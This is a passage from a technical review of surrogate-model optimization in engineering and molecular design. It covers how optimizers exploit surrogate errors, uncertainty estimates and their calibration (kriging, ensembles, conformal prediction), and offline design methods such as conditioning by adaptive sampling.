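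$$f(x)=g(h(x)),$$

where $h$ is the unknown, expensive quantity and $g$ is the known formula. Grey-box optimization fits a Gaussian process to $h$ and applies $g$ exactly.

Suppose the objective is the square of an error, $g(y)=y^2$, and the engineer has measured errors of −1 at $x=0$ and 3 at $x=1$. An ordinary surrogate is fitted only to the squared errors, 1 and 9, which suggest that the best design lies at or near $x=0$. But if the error varies continuously, it must be zero somewhere between the two designs, and a straight line through the measured errors puts that point at $x=0.25$. Because the grey-box model squares its predicted error, it also can't predict a negative objective, a kind of false optimum that an ordinary kriging model can produce.

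To choose the next test, the program draws possible values of $h$ from the Gaussian process, applies $g$ to each, and averages the improvements on the best result so far. If $g$ returns the objective for feasible designs and minus infinity for infeasible ones, this becomes the constrained expected improvement that Schonlau, Welch and Jones proposed in 1998. Astudillo and Frazier proved that the search converges to the global optimum under regularity conditions. In their experiments, it matched the final results of standard methods with less than a quarter of the evaluations. *Thinking inside the box* cites their 2021 extension to networks of functions, in which the output of one unknown function is an input to another.

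An optimizer can still exploit errors in $h$, and the formula can magnify them. If the surrogate underestimates a material's density by 20%, the exact formula gives a specific stiffness that is 25% too high.

### Equations as penalties

A physics-informed neural network uses a known equation during training. The training program minimizes

$$\text{mean squared data error}+\lambda\times\text{mean squared equation error},$$

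where the equation error is the amount by which a prediction fails to satisfy the law, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on it. The program can calculate this error even for designs that nobody has simulated, so the equation provides some information where data are missing.

The penalty discourages violations but doesn't forbid them. Suppose conservation of mass requires an outflow of 1.0, but numerical error in the training data gives 1.2. The prediction $q$ that minimizes $(q-1.2)^2+\lambda(q-1)^2$ is 1.10 when $\lambda=1$ and 1.02 when $\lambda=9$. No finite $\lambda$ brings $q$ to exactly 1, and a very large $\lambda$ can make the network fit the data poorly elsewhere. The penalty is also an average, so it can be low even if the network's predictions badly violate conservation of mass for a few unusual designs, and an optimizer that maximizes outflow would search for those designs.

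Sometimes an engineer can enforce a physical law exactly. If outflow must equal inflow, the network can predict one number and use it for both. The optimizer then can't exploit a mismatch between them, although the number may still be wrong.

### Getting the slopes right

Many optimizers follow a surrogate's gradient, so an error in its slope can matter more than an error in its value. Suppose the true objective is $x^2$ and the surrogate is $x^2+0.01\sin 100x$. The surrogate's value is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope can be off by 1. A gradient search that starts at $x=1$ and takes small steps will stop near $x=0.47$, at a local minimum that the true objective doesn't have. The true objective there is about 0.22, while its minimum is zero.

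Gong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Derivative-Informed Neural Operators with Application to Risk-Averse Shape Optimization*, give a theorem that connects the slope error to the error in the chosen design. Let $J$ be the true objective, $J_\theta$ the surrogate's version, $z^*$ the true optimum and $z^\dagger$ any design that satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum of the surrogate. Then

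$$\lVert z^*-z^\dagger\rVert\le\frac{1}{\lambda}\lVert\nabla J(z^\dagger)-\nabla J_\theta(z^\dagger)\rVert ,$$

$$J(z^\dagger)-J(z^*)\le\frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert\nabla J(z^\dagger)-\nabla J_\theta(z^\dagger)\rVert^2 .$$

The theorem requires the permitted designs to form a closed convex set and the true objective to be strongly convex with constant $\lambda>0$. Strong convexity means that the function has an upward curvature of at least $\lambda$ everywhere, so its slope grows by at least $\lambda$ for each unit of distance from the optimum. If no limit on the variables is active, the surrogate's slope at $z^\dagger$ is zero, so the slope error there equals the true slope. Dividing the true slope by $\lambda$ gives the greatest possible distance to the true optimum. In the example, $\lambda=2$ and the slope error is at most 1, so no false minimum can be more than 0.5 from the true one.

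The bound doesn't hold for a function with two valleys, because such a function isn't strongly convex. A surrogate could have exactly the right slope at the bottom of the worse valley. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is strict, but say that a strongly convex penalty on the shape can often satisfy it. They add that the result can also apply within a region around the optimum where the objective is strongly convex, but only to surrogate optima inside that region.

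One such surrogate is a neural operator, a network that predicts the whole solution of a physical equation, such as the flow around an object, from the object's shape and the operating conditions. It is trained to match the solution and the solution's derivatives with respect to the shape and the conditions, using a loss that adds the squared errors in both. Once the solver has found a solution, each directional derivative requires only one more linear solve, which often takes much less computation than finding the solution.

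Gong and colleagues tested these networks on a boundary-design problem and on shapes in two- and three-dimensional flows, all with uncertain conditions. The networks gave more reliable designs than ones trained without derivatives. They also required 10 to 100 times fewer solutions of the physical equations than direct optimization, even counting those used to produce the training data. But training reduces the average error over a sample of designs, while the theorem depends on the error at the design the optimizer chooses. Gong and colleagues concede that ordinary training usually can't guarantee a limit on the worst error.

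### Physical violations as a warning

A surrogate's violations of a physical law can also show where it is unreliable. *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design*, published in January 2026, tested this idea on surfaces that pass or block radio waves between 20 and 30 GHz. Each surface repeats a pattern of 18 by 18 pixels that are either metal or empty. Symmetry leaves 45 pixels free to vary, which allows about 35 trillion patterns. The researchers spent about two months simulating 10,000 random patterns and trained a network on 8,000 of them to predict transmission $T$ and reflection $R$ at each frequency.

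Both are complex numbers, which record the strength and timing of the wave. Because the electric field along the surface must be the same on both sides, they must satisfy $T=1+R$. The network was free to violate this law, and the researchers used the size of the violation as an uncertainty score:

$$|\mathrm{Re}\,T-\mathrm{Re}\,R-1|+|\mathrm{Im}\,T-\mathrm{Im}\,R| .$$

If the network predicts $R=-0.8$ and $T=0.3$, for example, the score is 0.1. On 1,000 test patterns, the rank correlation between this score and the actual prediction error was between 0.53 and 0.75, depending on the output. Disagreement among an ensemble of ten separately trained networks did about as well, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.75.

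The optimizer was a particle swarm, a group of candidate designs that change step by step to resemble the best ones found so far. In the standard version, each candidate follows both its own best design and the swarm's best. The researchers compared this with versions in which each candidate follows only its own best design, judged by the surrogate's prediction, one of the uncertainty scores, or the high-fidelity solver.

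They also tried a mixed search that runs the solver on one candidate in each of its 30 rounds. After ten preliminary rounds, the swarm moves towards the best verified designs. If two rounds bring no improvement, it moves towards designs with high uncertainty until a verified result improves. (The printed pseudocode selects the lowest uncertainty instead, which would make the search cautious rather than exploratory.)

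The table gives the percentage of 100 runs that found a pattern whose simulated transmission was within 0.1 of the target, on average across the frequencies.

| Search | Band-stop | Band-pass | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, following the swarm's best | 10% | 0% | 35 |
| Surrogate, each following its own best | 28% | 99% | 36 |
| Physical violation only | 23% | 96% | 108 |
| Ensemble disagreement only | 24% | 99% | 390 |
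| Mixed, with physical violation | 45% | 100% | 158 |
| Mixed, with ensemble disagreement | 52% | 100% | 444 |
| Solver for every candidate | 79% | 100% | 1,419 |

Band-pass patterns were more common in the data, yet the standard surrogate search failed every time on that target. The researchers suggest that the network tended to predict band-pass behaviour even for unfamiliar patterns. One overrated pattern could then become the swarm's best and attract all the other candidates. When each candidate followed its own best design instead, the search succeeded in 99% of runs with the same network.

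Part of the improvement in that comparison may come from verifying more varied designs. After the search, the researchers ran the solver on the best design recorded in each round. The standard version could record the same design round after round, while the other version recorded a new candidate each time.

On the band-stop target, the mixed search did much better than the surrogate alone. With physical violation, it took about a ninth as long as the full solver search. But the study included no mixed search without an uncertainty score. Following uncertainty alone did no better than following predictions, so the solver results fed back during the search may account for most of the gain. The abstract reports a success rate of over 50% for physics-informed uncertainty, but that figure matches the ensemble's 52%. Physical violation achieved 45% in about a third of the ensemble's computing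 time, and the difference in success rate could be chance.

### Errors that obey the law

The violation score can't detect errors that affect transmission and reflection equally. Suppose a surface has $R=-0.5+0.5i$ and $T=0.5+0.5i$, and the network predicts $R=-0.9+0.3i$ and $T=0.1+0.3i$. Both pairs satisfy $T=1+R$, so the score is zero. They also conserve energy, because the transmitted and reflected power add up to 100%. But the network predicts that the surface transmits 10% of the power, when it actually transmits 50%, so a search for a band-stop surface could wrongly select this design.

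A network forced to satisfy $T=1+R$ exactly could still make this error, and its violation score would be zero for every design, so the engineer would lose the warning.

A surrogate can also satisfy its equations perfectly and still be wrong if the equations leave out an important effect. In the classical theory of steady, incompressible flow without viscosity, a solid body of any shape has no drag. A network that learned this theory exactly would be useless for reducing drag. Co-kriging can correct the omission if the accurate model includes viscosity and the engineer runs it on enough designs. The trust-region search on the two-element airfoil overcame the same omission.

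If the accurate model has the same fault, only a physical test can reveal it; co-kriging and verification cannot. Measurements of real power modules revealed such a fault in Yeh's finite-element model.

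## Whether a surrogate knows where it is wrong, from 2001

Kriging can report that it has no uncertainty at all when its prediction is badly wrong, as in the sine wave that Jones sampled only at its crests. All $n$ results equal the estimated mean $\hat\mu$, and kriging estimates the function's variance as

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{(y-\mathbf 1\hat\mu)'R^{-1}(y-\mathbf 1\hat\mu)}{n}.$$

The estimate $\hat\sigma$ is zero, whatever the correlations in $R$, because every result equals the mean. The standard error at any design is a multiple of $\hat\sigma$, so it is zero even in the troughs, where the prediction is too high by 2. Cross-validation doesn't reveal the problem, because if the engineer leaves out one crest, a model fitted to the others predicts it perfectly.

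### Estimated parameters treated as known

The sine wave is an extreme case of the weakness that Jones found in two-stage methods, which treat parameters estimated from a few simulations as exact. The standard error can depend heavily on those estimates. Suppose a new design lies midway between two simulated ones. Assume also that the mean is known and the exponent in the correlation formula is 2. If the new design has a correlation of 0.9 with each neighbour, its standard error is $0.15\sigma$. If the correlation is 0.5, the standard error is $0.73\sigma$, almost five times as large. Both correlations may fit a handful of results about equally well, but maximum likelihood estimation gives only one value.

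Den Hertog, Kleijnen and Siem (2006) proved that the standard formula is wrong once the parameters are estimates, and that on average it gives too small a variance. Their remedy, in *The Correct Kriging Variance Estimated by Bootstrapping*, is a parametric bootstrap:

1. Treat the fitted kriging model as the truth, and draw random results from it for the simulated designs and the new design.
2. Refit all the parameters to the drawn results at the simulated designs, and predict the new design.
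3. Record the squared difference between this prediction and the value drawn for the new design.
4. Repeat many times and average.

The program re-estimates the parameters each time, so the average includes the error from estimating them. Kleijnen and Mehdad (2013) studied a refinement called conditional simulation, in which every random function passes through the engineer's actual results.

Published findings differ on how much the correction matters. In *Estimating the variance of the predictor in stochastic Kriging*, Kleijnen and Mehdad repeated a study of a simulated queue many times and found that the usual formula significantly underestimated the true variance. But in *Classic Kriging versus Kriging with bootstrapping or conditional simulation*, Mehdad and Kleijnen (2015) concluded that practitioners may ignore the bias, because ordinary kriging gives acceptable confidence intervals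 and estimates of the optimum. The bootstrap can't settle the matter when the sample is misleading, because it starts from the estimated parameters. If the estimated variance is zero, as for the sine wave, every random function it draws is flat.

A fully Bayesian analysis gives each parameter a prior distribution and averages over the values that remain plausible given the data, rather than choosing a single set. The squared standard error is then the average of $s^2$ over those values, plus the variance of the predictions across them. If correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 are equally plausible in the example above and give the same prediction, the standard error is about $0.52\sigma$.

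In the sine wave example, all five results are identical, so the estimated variance has to come from the prior. Suppose the engineer's prior for the variance is centred on 0.5, the true value, and carries as much weight as two observations. The five results then reduce the estimate to 0.17, a standard deviation of 0.41. The troughs still lie almost five standard deviations below the prediction, but expected improvement is now about 0.16 at designs with little correlation to the data, so efficient global optimization would continue instead of stopping at once.

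### Coverage at the designs an optimizer chooses

Engineers check a surrogate's error estimates in two related ways. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value, so a set of 95% intervals should have a coverage of 95%. The standardized error of a prediction is

$$z=\frac{y-\hat y}{s},$$

the actual error divided by the standard error. If the error estimates are right and the errors are normal, $z$ averages zero with a standard deviation of one, and 95% of its values lie between −1.96 and 1.96.

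Both measures depend on which designs the engineer tests. Suppose a surrogate's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, and its estimate of that standard deviation is correct for every design. An interval of 1.96 on either side of the prediction then contains the true value for 95% of random test designs. The table shows how often the interval contains the true value for the design with the highest prediction.

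| Designs compared | Coverage at the chosen design, all equally good | Coverage at the chosen design, quality varying as much as error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 78% | 86% |
| 100 | 8% | 60% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0% | 33% |

With 100 equally good designs, the winner's 95% interval contains the true value only if no design is overestimated by more than 1.96 standard deviations, which has a probability of $0.975^{100}$, or 8%. The winner's standardized error averages −2.5 instead of zero. In the last column, intervals from the correct posterior would restore 95% coverage, but only if the engineer knows how much the true quality varies.

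This calculation assumes that the standard error is right everywhere. An average over test designs can also hide a region where the standard error is wrong. If 2% of test designs lie far from the data and the intervals cover only 40% of those, but 96% of the rest, average coverage is still about 95%. For an optimizer that ends its search in that region, coverage is at most 40%.

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove that the design a surrogate ranks highest out of $N$ can be about $N$ times as likely to be seriously overrated as a random design. If the surrogate seriously overrates 0.1% of random designs, the chance can rise to 63% for its top choice from 1,000. They therefore propose testing the selection process itself. The engineer repeatedly draws a pool of candidates, lets the surrogate choose one, and runs the high-fidelity evaluation on that choice.

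To show with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of choices fail, the engineer needs 59 such evaluations without a failure. Testing random designs instead would take about 60,000 evaluations, because with pools of 1,000 the engineer would have to show that the overall error rate is below 0.005%. For Yeh's power module, 59 simulations would take about a week.

Ma and Zhao tested the audit by choosing settings and architectures for neural networks, where they knew every candidate's true result. Across 432 fitted surrogates, the rank correlation between a 120-round audit and search quality was between 0.80 and 0.94, depending on the task and the training data. The correlation between $R^2$ and search quality was as low as 0.33. But an audit applies only to one trained surrogate and one way of generating candidates, so an engineer who refits the surrogate after every simulation would have to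 repeat the audit each time.

### Ensembles that agree on the wrong answer

Neural networks have no built-in standard error, so engineers often train several from different random starting points, called a deep ensemble, and use the spread of their predictions. The spread measures only the errors on which the networks differ. The error of network $i$ at a design is $b+e_i$, where $b$ is the part that all the networks share and $e_i$ varies from one to the next. If $b$ is 3 and the $e_i$ have a standard deviation of 0.5, the spread is about 0.5 but the ensemble's prediction is wrong by about 3. Adding networks doesn't reduce the shared error. This error can be large when the networks have the same architecture and training data. For example, networks trained only on the crests of a sine wave may all predict a flat function.

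Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2025), in *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, tested the error estimates from an ensemble of five networks that predict a glider wing's lift, drag, loads and stability. They trained the networks on 73,000 of their 150,000 results from a fast flow solver. The ensemble's nominal 95% intervals contained all 14 outputs used in the optimization for only 17.5% of test cases. If the intervals were accurate and independent, all 14 would contain the true values in 49% of cases, so the number of outputs explains only part of the shortfall. The spread of the networks' predictions also correlated only weakly with the actual error, between 0.07 and 0.30 depending on the output.

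Ensembles were also overconfident in *Automated simulation-based design via multi-fidelity active learning and optimisation* (2025), a study of laser-driven fusion. Multiplying their uncertainties by about 3.5 made the coverage on test data almost perfect. A single factor corrects the average width of the intervals, but it can't add extra width at the designs where the networks share an error.

Dropout produces a spread of predictions from a single network. The program randomly switches off some of the network's nodes, makes a prediction, and repeats this many times. Suppose a prediction of 10 is the sum of 100 equal contributions, and the program drops each with a probability of 10% and scales up the rest to compensate. The predictions then have a standard deviation of 0.33. With the same weights, the standard deviation would be the same whether the network was trained on 50 designs or 50,000,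 so the spread does not directly measure how much data lies near a design.

Another approach puts a Gaussian process on top of a network. The network converts each design into a few learned features, and the Gaussian process uses distances between these features instead of between designs. Its standard error can be reliable only if designs unlike the training data also have features unlike those of the training data. Suppose the training plates differ mainly in thickness, so the network learns to ignore width. A plate ten times as wide as any in the data can then have the same features as a training plate, and the Gaussian process gives it a standard error of zero if the data are noiseless. Researchers have tried to prevent this by constraining the network so that designs that are far apart keep different features. A network can also predict its own reliability, as the airfoil surrogate NeuralFoil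 does, but that prediction may also be wrong far from the data.

Distance to the training data can't collapse in this way if the engineer measures it in the original variables. Fath Lipaei and colleagues used the average distance from a wing and its flight condition to the 20 nearest training cases, and excluded any case farther away than 95% of a separate calibration set. This removed 18% of the 16,384 wings in their search, but it doesn't show whether any of the removed wings were good. Distance also doesn't measure how fast the function changes. A prediction at a trough of the sine wave can be close to training points on two crests and still be wrong by 2. The physical-violation score can detect some errors close to the data, but only if the engineer knows a law that the prediction breaks.

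### Turning past errors into intervals

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from the surrogate's past errors. In the simplest version, the engineer holds out 99 simulated designs from the training data, uses the surrogate to predict each one, and ranks the errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 4 megapascals, the 90% interval for a new design is its prediction plus or minus 4 megapascals. If the new design comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This argument works for any surrogate and any distribution of errors, but a bad surrogate gets wide intervals.

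Engineers can also rank standardized errors, which makes the interval wider where the surrogate's estimated uncertainty is higher. Fath Lipaei and colleagues divided each error by the ensemble's spread plus a small constant, which keeps the interval from shrinking to almost nothing when the ensemble's members nearly agree. To cover all 14 outputs at once, they ranked 15,000 calibration cases by each case's largest standardized error. This gave a multiplier of 3.34, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary 95% normal interval. The table shows how often the intervals contained all 14 values. The second group of test cases came from the edges and extremes of the data.

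| 95% intervals | Ordinary test cases | Extreme test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble spread alone | 17.5% | 11.7% |
| Conformal, each output separately | 58.3% | 27.8% |
| Conformal, all outputs together | 94.7% | 73.8% |
| The same, with separate multipliers by distance from the data | 95.0% | 91.1% |

Coverage fell to 73.8% on the extreme cases because they didn't resemble the calibration set. Using separate multipliers, from 2.85 for the cases closest to the data to 5.96 for the most distant, recovered most of the loss but made the intervals for the extreme cases 55% wider on average.

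Optimization breaks the assumption behind the ranking argument, because the optimizer's curse makes the chosen design's error unlike those of the 99. In the example with 100 equally good designs, 95% conformal intervals would extend about 1.96 either side of the prediction, and the chosen design's interval would again contain its true value about 8% of the time.

Calibrating on the training designs is weaker still, because the surrogate has been fitted to those results and its errors there are usually smaller than at new designs. *Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization* (2026) calibrates this way, rescaling its upper and lower confidence bounds by separate factors. Separate factors are useful because an optimizer exploits errors in only one direction, but they can't correct for errors that appear only at new designs.

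Fath Lipaei and colleagues did check their intervals after optimization. They fixed a set of 20 wings from the search, then simulated each at three speeds. The joint intervals contained all the results in 58 of the 60 cases, and all 60 met the design requirements. This is good evidence that the whole procedure worked, but not that conformal intervals alone stay reliable after optimization, because the search also excluded designs far from the data and ranked the rest by the cautious end of each interval. The surrogate also had tens of thousands of training cases in eight variables. In addition, the 60 cases came from only 20 wings, which the researchers had picked partly for variety.

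### Correcting for the optimizer's influence

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues extended the method to designs that a search proposes using the surrogate (*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, 2022). They call the resulting change in the data "feedback covariate shift". "Covariate shift" means that the distribution of designs changes while the relation between design and performance stays the same. "Feedback" means that the new distribution depends on the old results, because the search uses a surrogate fitted to them.

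Their correction gives each past error a weight. Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of design $x$ in the training data, and $\tilde p_D(x)$ the density with which the search proposes $x$ when the surrogate is fitted to data $D$. The weight is proportional to

$$v(x;D)=\frac{\tilde p_D(x)}{p(x)}.$$

A past design counts for more if the search would have been likely to propose it. To find the interval for a new design, the program tries many possible values $y$ for its performance. For each value, it does the following:

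1. Add the new design to the data as if its result were $y$.
2. Leave out each design in turn, fit the surrogate to the others, and record the error at the design left out.
3. Weight each error by $v$, using the surrogate fitted without that design.
4. Keep $y$ in the interval if the new design's error is no larger than the weighted 90% quantile of all the errors.

Fannjiang and colleagues proved that the resulting 90% interval contains the true value with at least 90% probability, for any surrogate and any amount of data, provided the search proposes only designs that could have appeared in the training data.

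For example, suppose 99 past designs each have a weight of 1. If the new design also has a weight of 1, the interval allows for an error as large as the 90th smallest past error, as before. If its weight is 5, the interval allows for an error as large as the 94th smallest. If its weight is above 11, it accounts for more than 10% of the total weight, and the interval becomes infinite because the past data contain too little evidence about designs of that kind.

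Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on fluorescent proteins for which earlier researchers had measured all 8,192 combinations of 13 changes. They trained a surrogate on 96, 192 or 384 proteins and drew new ones with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\hat y}$, where a larger $\lambda$ makes the search favour high predictions more. At $\lambda=6$, a protein predicted to be 0.5 brighter than another is about 20 times as likely to be chosen. For blue fluorescence, coverage stayed close to the 90% target and reached at most 92.4%. But with 96 or 192 training proteins and $\lambda=6$, many intervals spanned the whole range of brightness in the data.

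In a second test, on virus shells for gene therapy, they trained a neural network on millions of examples. At the strongest setting, more than 17% of the designed sequences had infinite intervals.

The intervals can still help an engineer decide how hard to optimize. For red fluorescence, predicted brightness kept rising with $\lambda$, but beyond $\lambda=2$ the low end of the interval became less likely to exceed the brightness of an existing protein.

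The method is hard to apply to many engineering searches. It needs both densities, which Fannjiang and colleagues could calculate because they chose how to sample the proteins. An optimizer that always returns the single best design has no ordinary density to put in the formula, although an engineer can sometimes estimate one by running a randomized search many times. The guarantee is also an average over repeated draws of the data and one proposed design. If the engineer draws 100 designs and picks the one with the best prediction, the guarantee does not cover that choice.

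Computation is another limit. With 96 training proteins and 111 brightness values to try, a direct calculation would require fitting 10,767 models. A shortcut for linear models and Gaussian processes reduces this to 97. An engineer with plenty of data can avoid refitting by setting some aside for calibration, as in the virus experiment.

### Does better calibration lead to better designs?

Infill criteria use the standard error to decide which design to test, so more accurate standard errors should lead to better choices. *Online Calibrated and Conformal Prediction Improves Bayesian Optimization* (2021) proposed correcting the surrogate's uncertainties during the search, and reported that this sped up the tuning of machine-learning models. *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023) reported that correction lowered the final values on all four test functions. On the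 ten-variable Ackley function, the average fell from 14.6 to 10.9. But each average came from only five runs, and on the two-variable version the improvement, from 9.9 to 8.3, was less than half the reported variation of about 3.5. The function's true minimum is zero, so the searches ended far from it with or without the correction.

Foldager, Hansen and colleagues (2023) came to a different conclusion in a much larger study, *On the role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*. They ran 1,000 searches with each of four surrogates, using expected improvement on functions of one to ten variables. Each search started with ten random designs and added 90 more. They then repeated the searches with a correction based on leave-one-out cross-validation. In the table, calibration error is the average squared gap between stated and actual probabilities, so 0.017 corresponds to a typical gap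 of 13 percentage points. Shortfall is how much worse the final design was than the true optimum, on a standardized scale.

| Surrogate | Calibration error, before and after correction | Shortfall, before and after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.017, 0.012 | 0.0013, 0.0012 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.024, 0.017 | 0.0022, 0.0038 |
| Random forest | 0.039, 0.014 | 0.032, 0.040 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.119, 0.078 | 0.56, 0.59 |

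The correction improved calibration for every surrogate, but none then found clearly better designs. Across all four, worse calibration correlated with a larger shortfall, at 0.28. Within each type of surrogate, that relation disappeared or, for the Bayesian neural network, reversed. The overall correlation therefore arose mainly because Gaussian processes and ensembles were better calibrated and also better at optimization. The Bayesian neural network did worse than random search, which had a shortfall of 0.30.

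Foldager and colleagues also multiplied the standard errors by factors from 0.01 to 100. Small changes did little harm, but the designs got rapidly worse once the calibration error exceeded about 0.08. For the same calibration error, overconfident surrogates did better than underconfident ones, probably because expected improvement behaves more like random search when every standard error is large. Overconfidence did less harm here than in Jones's examples, perhaps because few of the test functions gave such misleading first samples.

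A search may also provide too few results to calibrate a surrogate. If an engineer checks perfect 95% intervals on 20 random designs, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. Reducing that to 0.49 would take 2,000 designs. A correction based on a few dozen results can therefore make a good surrogate worse. In a test on tuning neural networks, such a correction increased the calibration error of both the Gaussian process and the ensemble.

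But Foldager and colleagues measured calibration on 1,000 random designs, not on the designs that the optimizer proposed. They found that better average calibration doesn't reliably improve a search, but didn't establish whether better calibration at the proposed designs would. They call for measures better suited to optimization. Training on an optimizer's chosen designs instead of random ones raised the Gaussian process's calibration error on the random test set from 0.003 to 0.017. The increase may do little harm if calibration worsens only in regions the search has left.

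*Active learning-enabled multi-objective design of thermally conductive and mechanically compliant polymers* (2026) tracked calibration during the search by comparing predicted uncertainties with actual errors, pooling five rounds at a time. The normalized calibration error fell from 3.29 to 0.24 for stiffness under compression and from 1.05 to 0.63 for thermal conductivity, while the search kept finding better combinations of the two. The surrogate's predictions improved over the same period, so the study can't separate the benefit of better calibration from the benefit of more data.

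## Designing from a fixed data set without new tests, since 2019

Designers of proteins, drugs and materials often have to choose candidates using only past measurements. Making and measuring a new protein takes laboratory work, so the designer fits a surrogate to the existing data, searches it, and sends one batch of candidates to the laboratory at the end. Machine-learning researchers call this offline model-based optimization. Infill points, trust-region checks and evolution control need new measurements during the search, so designers cannot use them here.

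Expected improvement is no longer a suitable guide either, because optimism about unfamiliar designs is undesirable when no designs will be tested during the search (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022, *Design-Bench*).

Optimization using only old data can still find a design better than any in the data. Suppose performance is $-x^2-y^2$, and the data include the designs (0, 3) and (3, 0), which both score −9. If a surrogate has learned from enough such designs that $x$ and $y$ contribute separately, an optimizer can use it to combine the better value of each and find (0, 0), which scores zero.

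### Gradient ascent on a neural network

The simplest method trains a neural network $\hat f$ on the data, starts from a known design, and repeatedly moves in the direction in which the prediction rises fastest:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,\nabla\hat f(x_t),$$

where $\eta$ sets the step length. Adversarial examples arise in much the same way. An image classifier can misidentify a picture after tiny changes to its pixels, if someone calculates those changes from the network's gradient.

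Small errors add up when there are many variables. Suppose true performance is flat around a design, but the network has a false slope of 0.01 in every variable. Moving each variable by 0.1 up that slope raises the prediction by 0.003 with three variables, and by about 5 with 5,126, the number in one of the test problems below.

The usual defences against adversarial examples make a network respond smoothly to small changes in its input, and they don't always work for design problems. Smoothness is usually right for images, because changing a few pixels slightly doesn't change what a picture shows. But replacing one amino acid can ruin a protein. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, note that smoothing the surrogate may not help when the true function isn't smooth.

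### Molecules optimized against one scorer

*On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) drew attention to failures of this kind in drug design. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto repeated its main experiment in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (2022). The experiment used three data sets of 667 to 842 molecules, each tested against one protein target. Only 40 to 140 molecules in each set were active.

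Renz and colleagues split each set in half and trained three random forests. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, and its score here was the share of trees that classified a molecule as active. The first forest, trained on one half, gave the optimization score. The second used the same half but a different random seed, and the third used the other half. Three search programs then looked for molecules with a high optimization score.

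The optimization score rose, but the other two forests gave the same molecules much lower scores, which sometimes fell as the search went on. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the paper, reports that the gap was larger for the forest trained on the other half. Many high-scoring molecules also contained structures that a medicinal chemist would reject, such as nitrogen–fluorine bonds and long chains of atoms other than carbon.

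Renz and colleagues suggested stopping the search when the control scores stop rising. But holding back half of a set with 40 active molecules leaves only 20 for training the scorer.

Langevin and colleagues questioned whether the search had caused the gap. They set aside a tenth of each data set, added similar molecules to get smoother statistics, and scored them all with the three forests. The forests already disagreed on these molecules. Among those with the highest optimization scores, the score from the control forest trained on the other half of the data differed from the optimization score by about 0.3 on average. For one target, the best held-out molecules had optimization scores between 0.5 and 0.6, but this control forest scored them below 0.2. They then calculated the control scores to expect at each stage of the search if the forests disagreed only as much as they did on held-out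 molecules. The observed control scores did not fall below the expected range.

Langevin and colleagues also designed two fairer tests. In one, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves. In the other, they used larger forests and required at least three molecules in every final branch of a tree, so that a single odd molecule could not determine a prediction. In both tests the forests agreed on held-out molecules, and the gap largely disappeared during the search. But they also started the searches from the held-out molecules instead of a random sample of a large database, which may have kept the searches closer to the data, so the tests don't separate the effects of these changes.

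The two papers' findings are more compatible than they seem. Because of the optimizer's curse, molecules picked for one forest's high score tend to score lower on the others, even if no search produced them. Langevin and colleagues showed that this effect could explain the gap, but they did not rule out that the search widened it by exploiting the forest's errors. Under either explanation, the optimization score is too optimistic for a designer to rely on.

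Agreement between scorers is also weak evidence that a molecule will work, because all three forests can share an error. In Langevin and colleagues' fairer tests, one program still produced molecules with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and chains of sulphur atoms, even though the control forests scored its output about as highly as the first forest did. Reviewers of drug design still list the problem. *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design* calls exploiting a scorer's biases "reward hacking", and *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* includes "surrogate misalignment" among the persistent failures of molecule generators.

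### Keeping proposals near the data

One group of remedies limits the search to designs that resemble the training data. Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, first fit a generative model to the known designs. This model assigns each possible design a probability $p_0(x)$, which is high for designs like those in the data. If $S$ is the event that a design reaches the target performance, the method, known as CbAS, aims to draw designs with probability

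$$p(x\mid S)\propto P(S\mid x)\,p_0(x).$$

Suppose the surrogate gives design A a 90% chance of reaching the target and design B a 10% chance, but A is only a thousandth as probable as B under the generative model. A then scores 0.0009 and B scores 0.1, so the method ranks B far above A.

Designs that reach an ambitious target are so rare under $p_0$ that random sampling would almost never produce one. CbAS therefore raises the target gradually, using a second generative model $q_t$ that begins as a copy of $p_0$:

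1. Draw designs from $q_t$.
2. Set the target $S_t$ at a high value among their predictions, and never lower it.
3. Give each design the weight $\dfrac{p_0(x)}{q_t(x)}\,P(S_t\mid x)$.
4. Refit the generative model to the weighted designs, and repeat.

The ratio in step 3 ties the search to the original data. If $q_t$ produces a design 20 times as often as $p_0$ would, the ratio divides that design's weight by 20. Without the ratio, each round would start from the previous round's output, and the search could drift steadily away from the data.

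Brookes and colleagues tested the method on protein fluorescence in a simulation. They fitted a Gaussian process to real measurements and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained surrogates on 5,000 proteins from the dimmest fifth, using either a single network or an ensemble of five or 20. CbAS found the brightest proteins of the eight methods compared. The three methods that ignored $p_0$ ended up with proteins whose brightness the surrogate greatly overestimated. One of these maximized the probability of improvement, which takes the surrogate's uncertainty into account, but even an ensemble's uncertainty estimate did not keep the search where the surrogate was reliable.

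Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, retrain the surrogate as the search moves, without collecting any new data. ("Oracle" is their word for a surrogate.) If the search currently proposes designs with density $p_\theta$, each past result gets the weight

$$w_i=\frac{p_\theta(x_i)}{p_0(x_i)},$$

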